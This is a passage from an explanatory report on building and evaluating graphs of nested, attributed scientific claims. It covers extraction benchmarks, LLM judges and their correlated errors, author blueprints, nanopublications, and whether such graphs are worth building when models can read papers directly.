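However, accurate notes do not guarantee good answers. In another experiment by Saxena and colleagues, small models read five connected scenes and answered questions such as how a character's beliefs had changed. Giving the models a correct table of what the character believed, felt, intended and did in each scene raised Qwen's score only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%. Stronger models would probably make better use of the table. For a simple question such as who disputes Chen's finding, an agent can also query its notes directly instead of relying on the model to read them correctly.

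## How should the extraction of nested claims be tested?

The usual way to test an extraction program is to compare its output with a list of correct statements and calculate precision and recall. For nested claims, a graph can score well on this test and still get a dispute badly wrong.

Suppose a program reads the sentence about drug D and stores two statements as facts:

- Drug D lowers mortality.
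- Confounding explains Chen's finding.

The reference answer has four statements: the one about the drug, Chen's finding, Ortiz's argument and Rao's rejection of that argument. A lenient scorer compares only subjects, relations and objects, so it matches the first output to the statement about the drug and the second to Ortiz's argument. Both outputs match, so precision is 100%. They cover two of the four reference statements, so recall is 50% and F1 is 67%.

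Suppose an output counts as correct only if it also has the right holder and the right degree of commitment. The program should have attributed the first statement to Chen and the second to Ortiz, with a "may". It did neither, so precision and recall are both zero. These scores seem fairer, because the program's graph would mislead more people than an empty one.

Real systems show a similar gap. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, scored seven models on FactBank, the news corpus that labels chains of holders. An answer counted only if the holder, the event and the degree of commitment were all right. These are the F1 scores of the four best models, after a separate program had picked out the events:

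| Model | All holders | The author | People the author quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o1 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |

The first column alone suggests that the models handled attribution fairly well. Scores in the last column are low partly because of FactBank's conventions, such as labelling a company called "Trurit Inc." with the single word "Inc." Without a step that converted names to this style, R1 scored only 17.5 on quoted holders. But wrong holders were still its most common error, at 123 out of 326. All these models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

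Strict scores also fall quickly as chains get longer. For each layer, a program has to choose the holder, the hedge, the polarity (whether the holder affirms or denies the claim) and the target, meaning the claim that the layer is about. If each choice is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, whole chains are right this often:

| Nesting depth | Choices | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|
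| 1 | 4 | 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.95¹² ≈ 54% |

The independence assumption is only illustrative. If all the errors fell in the same few sentences, 95% of the depth-three chains would be right, but if no two errors fell in the same sentence, only 40% would be. An evaluation should therefore measure the accuracy of whole chains directly, and also report it for each choice so that developers know what to fix.

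### Scores by nesting depth

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, report scores by depth for 895 short stories. A model has to list the facts of each story and what every character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Here are the F1 scores for four of the nine models:

| Model | Overall | Depth 0 (facts) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
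| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

Mistral Small was the best of the nine models at extracting plain facts but only sixth at extracting what a character believes. Most models' performance dropped far more from facts to beliefs than from simple beliefs to nested ones. If the same is true of papers, the main difficulty is attributing a claim to anyone at all, and each further layer of attribution adds less.

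However, the stories provide little evidence about sentences as deep as the one about drug D, because only 104 of the 22,343 reference statements have a depth of three. At an accuracy of 54%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 chains at a given depth, and about five with 400.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

A program can get many sentences right by habit. If it attaches "may" to every argument, it will be right whenever the author hedged. One remedy is to change one thing in a sentence and check that the graph changes in the same place and nowhere else. Nguyen and Salim's questions about belief, in which only the verb changed, worked this way. For the drug D sentence, the changes could include:

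| Change to the sentence | What should change in the graph |
|---|---|
| "may explain" becomes "explains" | The hedge on Ortiz's argument |
| "unconvincing" becomes "convincing" | Rao's attitude |
| "Ortiz's" becomes "Diaz's" | The holder of the argument |
| "Rao" and "Chen" trade places | The holders of the finding and the objection |

A program should get credit only if it handles both versions of a sentence correctly. A program that always writes "may" would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs. KaBLE lacks this protection, because the right answer to its questions about whether someone holds a belief is always "yes".

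Edited sentences tend to be short, with the holder named right next to the claim. Test designers should therefore also edit longer passages from real papers, for example by changing the holder's name where it appears three sentences before the claim.

### Questions put to the finished graph

Two correct graphs can look quite different, especially if they use different schemas. Answering the same questions from each graph avoids comparing them node by node.

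Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, called MINE, in *KGGen*. It has 100 articles of about 1,000 words, with 15 facts from each. For each fact, a program finds the most similar nodes in the graph and collects everything within two links of them. A language model then decides whether the fact follows from what the program collected. Their own extractor, KGGen, scored 66%. The best result in *SocraticKG* (2026) was 96.3%, so the test is nearly solved.

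MINE would be a poor test for nested claims because it could reward flattening. If one of the 15 facts were "drug D lowers mortality", a graph that contained it as a fact would pass, while a graph that correctly attributed it to Chen might fail. The marking also seems lenient. One of MINE's facts is that decentralisation gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. KGGen's graph passed with separate triples for cryptocurrencies being decentralised and for their providing control over funds, although neither triple links decentralisation to control. By that standard, a graph could pass by mentioning Rao, Ortiz and Chen near each other.

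Better questions would target particular mistakes:

| Question | Right answer | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph itself assert that drug D lowers mortality? | No | Flattening |
| Whose argument is it that confounding may explain the finding? | Ortiz's | Wrong holder |
| Does Rao accept Ortiz's argument? | No | Wrong polarity |
| Does Ortiz deny that drug D works? | Not stated | Treating doubt about a study as denial |
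| Does Rao accept Chen's finding? | Not stated | Treating a defence as agreement |

The last question is the most revealing because many readers would guess "yes", although Rao rejects only one objection to the finding and might still have others. In a multiple-choice version, each wrong option can match a known mistake. *ZenGen* (2026) does this for stories, where one wrong option might give the right belief but the wrong source for it.

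Whoever answers the questions must see only the graph, because a model that can also see the paper may answer correctly even if the graph is wrong. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrongly recorded in its list of beliefs that a character knew about an event that happened while the character was away. A few correct answers therefore don't guarantee that the rest of the graph is right.

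### Turning the graph back into text

In a round-trip test, a program turns the graph back into sentences and someone compares them with the original. The flat graph from the start of this section would come back as "Drug D lowers mortality. Confounding explains Chen's finding." Even a reader who knows nothing about graphs can see that Ortiz, Rao and the "may" are missing.

An extractor that copies the whole sentence into a text field will pass the test perfectly, so the program that writes the sentences should not see any stored quotations. If a language model writes the sentences, it may guess a hedge that the graph lacks or drop one that it contains. Fixed templates, such as "[holder] argues that [claim]", produce clumsy prose but avoid this problem.

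*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used questions instead of sentences. For each part of a graph that described a model's reasoning about a study, GPT-5 wrote five questions and answered them twice, once from the graph and once from the study. The part failed if any pair of answers differed. This test was too strict. At first, 49.6% of Qwen3-32B's lines of reasoning passed, and 81.1% passed after one of the researchers rechecked the failures. Many questions were too general or asked for a different level of detail than the study gave.

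### Scoring the whole graph at once

Linguists already use a score called Smatch to compare whole graphs. It is the standard score for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a format that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Smatch pairs the nodes of two graphs so that as many triples as possible match, then calculates F1 from the matches.

The RDF 1.2 encoding of the drug D sentence has seven triples. If a program's only error is to connect Rao's "finds unconvincing" to Chen's finding instead of Ortiz's argument, six of the seven triples still match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 86%. But the graph now shows Rao criticizing the study that Rao was defending against an objection. If the program's only error is to omit the "may", precision is 100%, recall is 86% and F1 is 92%.

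Opitz and Frank (2022), in *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, found the same problem in practice. They examined two programs whose Smatch scores matched or exceeded the usual agreement between people. People judged 800 of the programs' graphs and found only 58% to 69% acceptable, depending on the program and the text. One graph scored 0.88 despite leaving out that an odd little voice had woken the speaker, while two graphs that scored only 0.2 were fine. Opitz and Frank chose sentences on which the two programs differed, so their sample may have included more difficult cases than usual.

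Researchers have responded by splitting the overall score into separate ones. *An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) argues that Smatch weights errors unevenly and proposes a separate score for each of several parts of the task. In its example, a graph with three mistakes in named entities scored 56, while one with six wrong labels scored 78. *SMATCH++* (2023) adds scores for cause, location, quantity and tense, which show larger differences between programs than the overall score does. A test of claim graphs could likewise score holders, hedges, polarity and targets separately.

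Smatch also pairs unrelated nodes if that raises the score. In *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, Zeman and Gamba (2026) pair nodes mainly by the words they came from and leave the rest unpaired. On 209 English sentences, this lowered a simple program's F1 from 32 to 25, but the remaining matches are more meaningful. Claim graphs that store a quotation with each claim could use the same method to stop a scorer from pairing Rao's objection with Ortiz's just because both are objections.

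### Who writes the answers, and who marks them?

All of these tests need reference answers, and careful readers often disagree about hedges and relations. A benchmark should keep every reader's answer instead of only the final one. It can then report scores separately for passages where everyone agreed, and accept more than one answer where the text is ambiguous.

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges. The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of system. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, every model's score rose by 14 to 19 points. When they kept the judge but had a different model write the reference answers, scores rose by 2 to 7 points. The ranking stayed mostly the same both times, so these scores are better for comparing systems than for deciding whether one is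 good enough to use.

A panel of several judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three such judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges increased the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a panel of three.

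Judging claim graphs is a different task, so the correlation could be higher or lower. There is some reason to worry about hedges and negation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised judging model whose developer warns that it may read scope and negation too literally. Ordinary language models that were told to pay attention to scope and negation repeated nearly all of its confident errors, though literal reading is only one possible explanation. If an extractor and its judge both attach "may" to the wrong claim, the judge will mark the error as correct.

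Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For claim graphs, some of these examples should contain deliberate errors. *Drift Inspector* (2026) mixed 44 deliberately faulty claims with 136 real ones. A test designer could take correct graphs, swap a claim's holder or delete a hedge, and measure how often the judge detects the change.

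### Comparing human and model reasoning

An August 2026 study by Ghafoor and colleagues shows why a different graph is not always wrong. It used 84 false health claims that cite real studies, each with an expert's explanation of how the claim misrepresents the cited study. Three models read the cited studies and judged the claims. GPT-5 then turned the experts' and models' explanations into graphs that link each claim to the cited study's context and findings, the reasons to reject the claim, and the type of fallacy involved.

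A model's line of reasoning matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and the text was similar enough. If it did not match, further checks tested whether the study supported it and whether it was relevant and sufficient to reject the claim:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the claim incorrect | 74.6% | 44.6% | 73.4% |
| Lines of reasoning | 158 | 84 | 127 |
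| Matched the expert's | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Differed but were valid | 62.7% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Failed the checks | 18.3% | 13.1% | 19.7% |

A test that accepted only the expert's reasoning would have failed at least 81% of the models' lines of reasoning, most of which appeared sound. Claude rejected the fewest false claims, but when it did reject one, its reasoning passed more often than the other models' did.

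The figures for valid reasoning could be too high, because the three models under test also served as the judges, and the one researcher who did the manual checks knew which model had produced each output. The verdicts are also hard to interpret. Every claim was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and all three models rejected more claims when they had not seen the study.

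Extraction also allows fewer valid answers than fact-checking does. Two curators might reasonably disagree about whether Ortiz "disputes" or "undercuts" the finding, but not about whose argument it is. The graphs in this study have no field for who holds a claim, so the study did not test attribution.

### Is there a benchmark for nested scientific claims?

There does not seem to be one. FactBank has chains of holders but consists of news, and *OmniToM* reports scores by depth but uses stories. Datasets of scientific claims mostly stop at one layer or leave out nested claims on purpose:

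- *Drift Inspector* tells its extractor to exclude claims from earlier work, and *RIGOURATE* (2026) does not count a reference to earlier work as a claim.
- *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in peer reviews, filters out speculative statements.
- *SciClaims* (2025) tells its model to leave out "narrative context", which could easily include who said what.
- CLAIM-BENCH, from Javaji and colleagues, asks for novel findings or advances, so a report of someone else's finding would not qualify.
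- *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* does label reported claims, but 95% of its records are the authors' own claims.
- *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) has a "dispute" link between papers, and Ding and colleagues label one paper's stance on another, but neither format can represent a reply to a dispute.

These choices suit the datasets' purposes. Someone who wants to know what a paper contributes doesn't need its account of an old argument. But a system could do well on all of these datasets and still lose the nesting in the drug D sentence.

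A benchmark for nested claims would need:

- Passages from review articles, discussion sections and published replies in several fields, including some where the holder's name is several sentences away from the claim.
- About 400 chains at each depth from one to three, along with plain statements, to catch programs that invent holders.
- The holder, attitude, hedge, polarity and target of every layer, labelled independently by at least two readers.
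- Edited versions of some passages, and questions whose answers include "not stated".
- A hidden set of recent passages that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

This would take a lot of work. Bawatneh and colleagues' project required more than 1,000 hours of human effort, and people fully labelled only 21 stories before Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over the labelling. Sentences with a depth of three may also be hard to find. But even 100 chains per depth would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one on FactBank, where the best model scored 77.6 on the author's own claims and 25.3 on everyone else's.

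## Is a claim graph worth building when a model can read the papers?

A doctor who wants to know who disputes Chen's finding could give a language model the relevant papers and ask. For a single question about a few papers, this is probably better than a claim graph, which takes work to build, check and keep up to date. The case for a graph is stronger when many people need the same records, or when someone needs to be confident that nothing is missing.

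### The cost of checking

Ma (2026) argues in *Toward an Engineering of Science* that AI has made papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check. Writing a plausible paper used to take time and expertise, which kept out many worthless ones. Ma worries that unreliable papers, surveys and reviews will now pile up faster than researchers can filter them out. In one sign of this, *Nature* reported that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

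Better models would help check papers, but Ma doubts they would be enough. Paper mills, which sell fake papers, can keep using the cheapest model. A better model also lets one person produce many more papers, while someone still has to check each one separately.

Checking a paper's argument takes work partly because of the way researchers write. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and what the argument assumes, but writes it all as continuous prose. Every reader who wants to check the argument then has to work out its structure again. Ma proposes that the author record the structure once.

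Suppose building a claim graph for a paper takes the author eight hours and saves each careful reader 30 minutes. The total time saved matches the author's eight hours after 16 careful readers, which many papers may never get. Even for papers that do, the author does all the work for the readers' benefit.

### Blueprints

Ma calls these records blueprints. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to split a long proof into small statements that different people can work on. Software can confirm that each step of a proof is correct, but it can't do this for a drug study, so a blueprint is meant only to make an argument easier to inspect.

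A blueprint is a typed graph. Its main nodes are claims, evidence and assumptions, and there are others for definitions, open questions, objections (called "risks") and explanations that don't divide neatly. The links are "supports", "expands", "contradicts", "addresses" and "relates". Part of a blueprint for Chen's paper might look like this:

| Node | Type | Status | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug D lowers mortality | Claim | Supported | – |
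| Fewer treated patients died | Evidence | Cited | Supports the claim |
| Both groups were equally ill | Assumption | Questioned | Supports the claim |
| Doctors may have favoured mild cases | Risk | Noted | Contradicts the assumption |

A reviewer who knows how hospitals choose patients could check the assumption without studying the rest of the paper. Chen can add any answer to the objection as a node that "addresses" the risk. A program also warns about suspicious patterns, such as circular support or a claim marked "supported" that has nothing supporting it. These are only warnings, because the program cannot assess the quality of the evidence.

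A node in this format has an identifier, a type, a status, a label and optional text. It has no field for who holds the claim, which nested claims need. This does little harm in a blueprint of one paper, where the claims are mostly the author's own. But if someone combines the blueprints of Chen, Ortiz and Rao, the graph will not show who holds each claim unless the names are in the text.

Another objection is that a paper mill could use AI to generate a tidy blueprint for a fake study, with every claim properly linked to invented evidence. The blueprint would pass the program's checks, so a reviewer would still have to look at the data. Blueprints might make checking easier, but faking a study would still take less effort than it once did.

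Ma has built a prototype but describes the saving as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean measuring how long blueprints take to write, how much time they save reviewers, and whether reviewers find more errors with them.

### Records that anyone can reuse

A more ambitious proposal, which its supporters call an epistemic stack, is to build a shared public record instead of a separate graph for each paper. Language models would do the clerical work of linking claims to their sources, evidence and counterarguments. Anyone who investigated a question would save these links, so the next person would not have to start again.

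Users or their AI assistants would decide what to trust, since the shared record would not include official verdicts on claims. The graphs described earlier that keep judgements separate from evidence work the same way.

An open record would attract bad-faith contributions as well as honest mistakes. A company that sells drug D could add every favourable study and leave out the others. The record would therefore need to show who contributed each link and who has endorsed or challenged it. Supporters expect getting people to use such a system to be harder than building it.

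### What happened when authors formalised claims

The best evidence on whether researchers can do this work comes from a special issue of the journal *Data Science*. Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues (2022), in *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing*, invited researchers to take a claim from a published paper and express it in formal logic. Eighteen researchers submitted 15 formalised claims, and the journal accepted them all. They also wrote their reviews and replies as nanopublications, which are small packages of triples.

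Each author filled in a template with five slots. For drug D, it might look like this:

- **Context:** patient over 65
- **Subject:** treatment with drug D
- **Qualifier:** generally
- **Relation:** inhibits
- **Object:** death

Here, "generally" means in at least 90% of cases. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients die, compared with 80 of every 1,000 treated ones. The drug then prevents death in about 2% of patients, so "generally" is badly wrong. "Sometimes" would be true, but it would omit the size of the effect and the fact that Chen compared two groups.

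Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in the final version of their paper that formal representations give up some nuance and detail for precision. In their own example, about stress in the cells of rat brains, the 90% figure was a guess, which the original researchers would ideally have made themselves. The template also has no slot for how certain a claim is.

One of the 15 claims is that the relative size of the neocortex, a part of the brain, "never" affects the size of social groups. If the original study merely failed to find an effect, this is another case of confusing "was not shown to" with "was shown not to".

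The authors were fairly positive. In a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, they rated the idea 4.32 for ease of understanding and the template about 3 for ease of filling in. Their confidence in their own formalisations averaged 4.0, and their interest in publishing more averaged 4.05.

But Bucur and colleagues invited people who already had experience with RDF or similar technologies, and still held 24 individual sessions to help them. Four of the eight authors who wrote enthusiastic comments also said the process was harder than they had expected. The study shows that willing experts can formalise one claim each with a lot of help, but not that busy researchers without that background would do it for every claim in a paper.

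### Vocabularies that don't match or don't last

The 15 formalised claims used 44 types of thing, 26 of which had to be created, such as "patient undergoing PCI" (a heart procedure). If every special issue added this many, a program would soon have to work out which of thousands of new types mean the same thing.

One author worried that people could formalise the same claim in several ways, making the results hard to combine. Bucur and colleagues reply that this should not matter in principle because the formal meaning is explicit, but that is true only if someone has also defined how the types relate to each other. A program cannot infer from the formulas alone that "patient undergoing PCI" and "angioplasty patient" overlap.

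Vocabularies also age. Bucur and colleagues note that existing ones are often hard to find or understand, with poor documentation, versioning problems and identifiers that no longer lead anywhere. Ma lets each project change the built-in vocabulary, so a field can add what it needs, but this makes graphs harder to merge.

The best protection against an incomplete schema is to keep the original passage with every claim. If the schema turns out to lack a field for dose, a model can reread the passages and add the doses, which used to require a team of curators. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because extracting again can introduce new errors and someone has to check the result.

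### Why would authors bother?

Researchers proposed nanopublications in 2010, and the signed network is still tiny compared with the literature. One explanation is that authors get little credit for the work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) similarly argues that registered reports, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, and journals for negative results failed to preserve much of the research process because documenting it was a separate task that nobody rewarded.

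Bucur and colleagues tried to reward researchers for formalising claims by publishing each one as a citable journal article. This might work for a special issue, but most researchers would not make time for such articles until universities valued them.

Liu and colleagues try to remove the task instead, by having a program write a structured record at the end of each session researchers spend working with AI agents. Researchers increasingly work this way, and their conversations with the agents already contain many of the decisions, failed experiments and reasons that a paper omits. The program turns these conversations into a record of claims, evidence, code and what the researchers tried. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also favours publishing such records alongside the ordinary paper, so that AI agents can look up the level of detail they need.

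This is the most promising answer to the incentive problem, though it doesn't help with work that leaves no digital trace, such as much of laboratory biology. The current format would also be a poor fit for nested claims. To save space, it removes hedges and relies on provenance to show which statements involve judgement, so a record of Ortiz's work could easily lose the "may".

### Can a model rebuild the graph when someone needs it?

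Today, the most serious objection to building a claim graph is that a strong model can answer a question on demand by searching the literature, following references and working out who disagrees with whom. Nobody has to maintain a graph, and the answer benefits from the newest model.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary text search with several systems that build a graph of a document collection in advance. In each case, a model could search repeatedly and change its queries based on what it found. Repeated searching greatly improved ordinary text search and narrowed its gap with the graphs, especially when the model had been trained to search. Graphs kept an advantage on complex questions that required combining several facts, provided that enough people used them to justify building them.

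These were general question-answering tests, and the graphs did not record who held a claim, so the results could differ for scientific disputes. A claim graph might help more there because it has links for objections, or less because it is harder to build correctly.

One reply to the objection is that a model cannot recover what a paper leaves out. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. If Chen never wrote down how the hospital chose patients for drug D, a model cannot find it by searching. However, this is a reason for authors to record more, which they could do in an ordinary appendix.

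### Do people and models do better with structured claims?

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, asked two small models to judge whether 300 claims were true. When the models also received triples from DBpedia, the graph derived from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.33% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67% to 84.00%.

This is weak support for graphs, because without the triples the models had to answer from memory. Giving them the matching Wikipedia articles might have helped just as much. The claims also came from DBpedia, so the graph was bound to be relevant. And the prompt with triples included worked examples of how to reason, which could explain some of the gain.

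The gain was also uneven. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.03% both with and without triples on claims that required a chain of several facts. Each claim came only with triples directly connected to the things it mentioned, so the later links in a chain may have been missing. Someone who asks which findings depend on Chen's would need those links.

Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which a model answered questions from either their structured records or the usual paper and code. Overall accuracy was 93.7% with the records and 72.4% with the paper and code. Much of that gap arose because the records contained extra information, such as failed experiments. On questions about real papers that the paper itself could answer, accuracy was 96.7% with the records and 89.8% with the paper and code. Structure may therefore account for about seven points, although the records included much more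 than a claim graph does.

People may benefit less than models. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits both an AI's answer and the papers behind it into claims. It shows which claims in the answer match the papers and which relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA used it to edit AI-written text about Mars missions, and also did a similar task with an interface that simply linked sentences to sources:

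| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made the researchers trust the model less, and they found the interface harder to use. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers still left about as much of the model's text unchanged, and the small difference in this measure of reliance was not significant.

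The test conditions were hard on PaperTrail, because participants had about 20 minutes per task and a new question took around 90 seconds to answer. One participant admitted to relying on the AI more because time was short. The study also counted edits without judging them, so it cannot show whether PaperTrail led to more accurate text or whether the lower trust was justified. Still, it suggests that researchers won't necessarily check claims just because a tool lets them. A graph may be more useful if software uses it to flag specific problems, such as a retracted source, than if readers have to explore it themselves.

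### Who should write the graph?

| Writer | Cost | Main risk of error | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hours of work with little reward | Leaving out weaknesses | Their names are on the paper |
| Curators | Highest, because they have to read other people's work | Misreading a specialised argument | They can sign entries and correct them |
| Models | Lowest | Repeating the same mistake in thousands of papers | None, unless someone takes responsibility for the output |

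Authors know best what they meant, but they have an interest in making their arguments look strong. Their graphs also go out of date. Chen's graph of a 2021 paper won't contain Ortiz's 2023 objection unless someone updates it, and Chen has little reason to.

Curators can be more neutral, and they can connect papers whose authors ignore each other. But at two minutes per claim, a curator would need almost 17 years of full-time work to get through a million claims.

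Models can read all the papers, and a program described earlier turned a paper into a small graph and scored it for about $0.15. But at a 5% error rate, a model would still get 50,000 of a million claims wrong. If it tends to attribute objections to the review that reports them instead of to their original source, it will make that mistake in every field.

A model should draft the graph, authors should confirm the claims from their own papers, and curators should check the claims that many others depend on. The graph should record which of these steps each claim has been through. Liu and colleagues label each entry as coming from the researcher or the AI, and treat the AI's entries as suggestions until the researcher confirms them. Doing the same in a claim graph would let users ignore anything that no person has checked.

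### Where a graph is most useful

A graph can help users judge whether a list of objections is complete. A model searching for criticism of Chen's finding may stop before it has found every objection, so a user who gets three can't easily tell whether there are more. A graph can record which papers its builders have processed, so its maintainers could report that they had read all 400 papers citing Chen and found 12 objections. A model could also read all 400 on request, but that would be most of the work of building the graph, so whoever paid for it might as well save the results.

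Such a list is only as complete as the extraction. On two sets of test passages, PaperTrail's method found 62% and 88% of the claims that other people or models had marked. If it did equally well on objections, it would miss between 6 and 19 out of 50. For this purpose, it would be worth having a second model look for what the first one missed, even if that added false alarms.

A claim graph makes past decisions easier to audit. If a hospital recommends drug D in March and has to explain the decision a year later, a model that searches the literature again will find newer papers and may describe the old ones differently. A version of the graph saved in March shows which claims and objections were available then and who had entered them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give similar reasons for extracting claims from papers in advance: every user gets the same claims, and others can inspect them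 separately from the model's answers.

**Tracing what depends on a retracted result.** If Chen retracts the paper, someone has to find the work that relied on it. Suppose 30 papers cite Chen and 30 others cite each of those. That makes 930 papers to check, and most of them probably mention the finding only in passing. A graph that records which papers rely on the result, and which only cite it, could reduce these to a short list for people to review. A missing link would leave an affected paper off that list, so if the result concerns a drug that patients are taking, it would be safer to have a model search the other papers too.

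A few hundred papers about one disputed treatment would be enough to start with, since none of these uses requires a graph of all of science. A small team could check the most important claims by hand. The people who need the answers could pay for the work, so it wouldn't depend on authors doing it for free.
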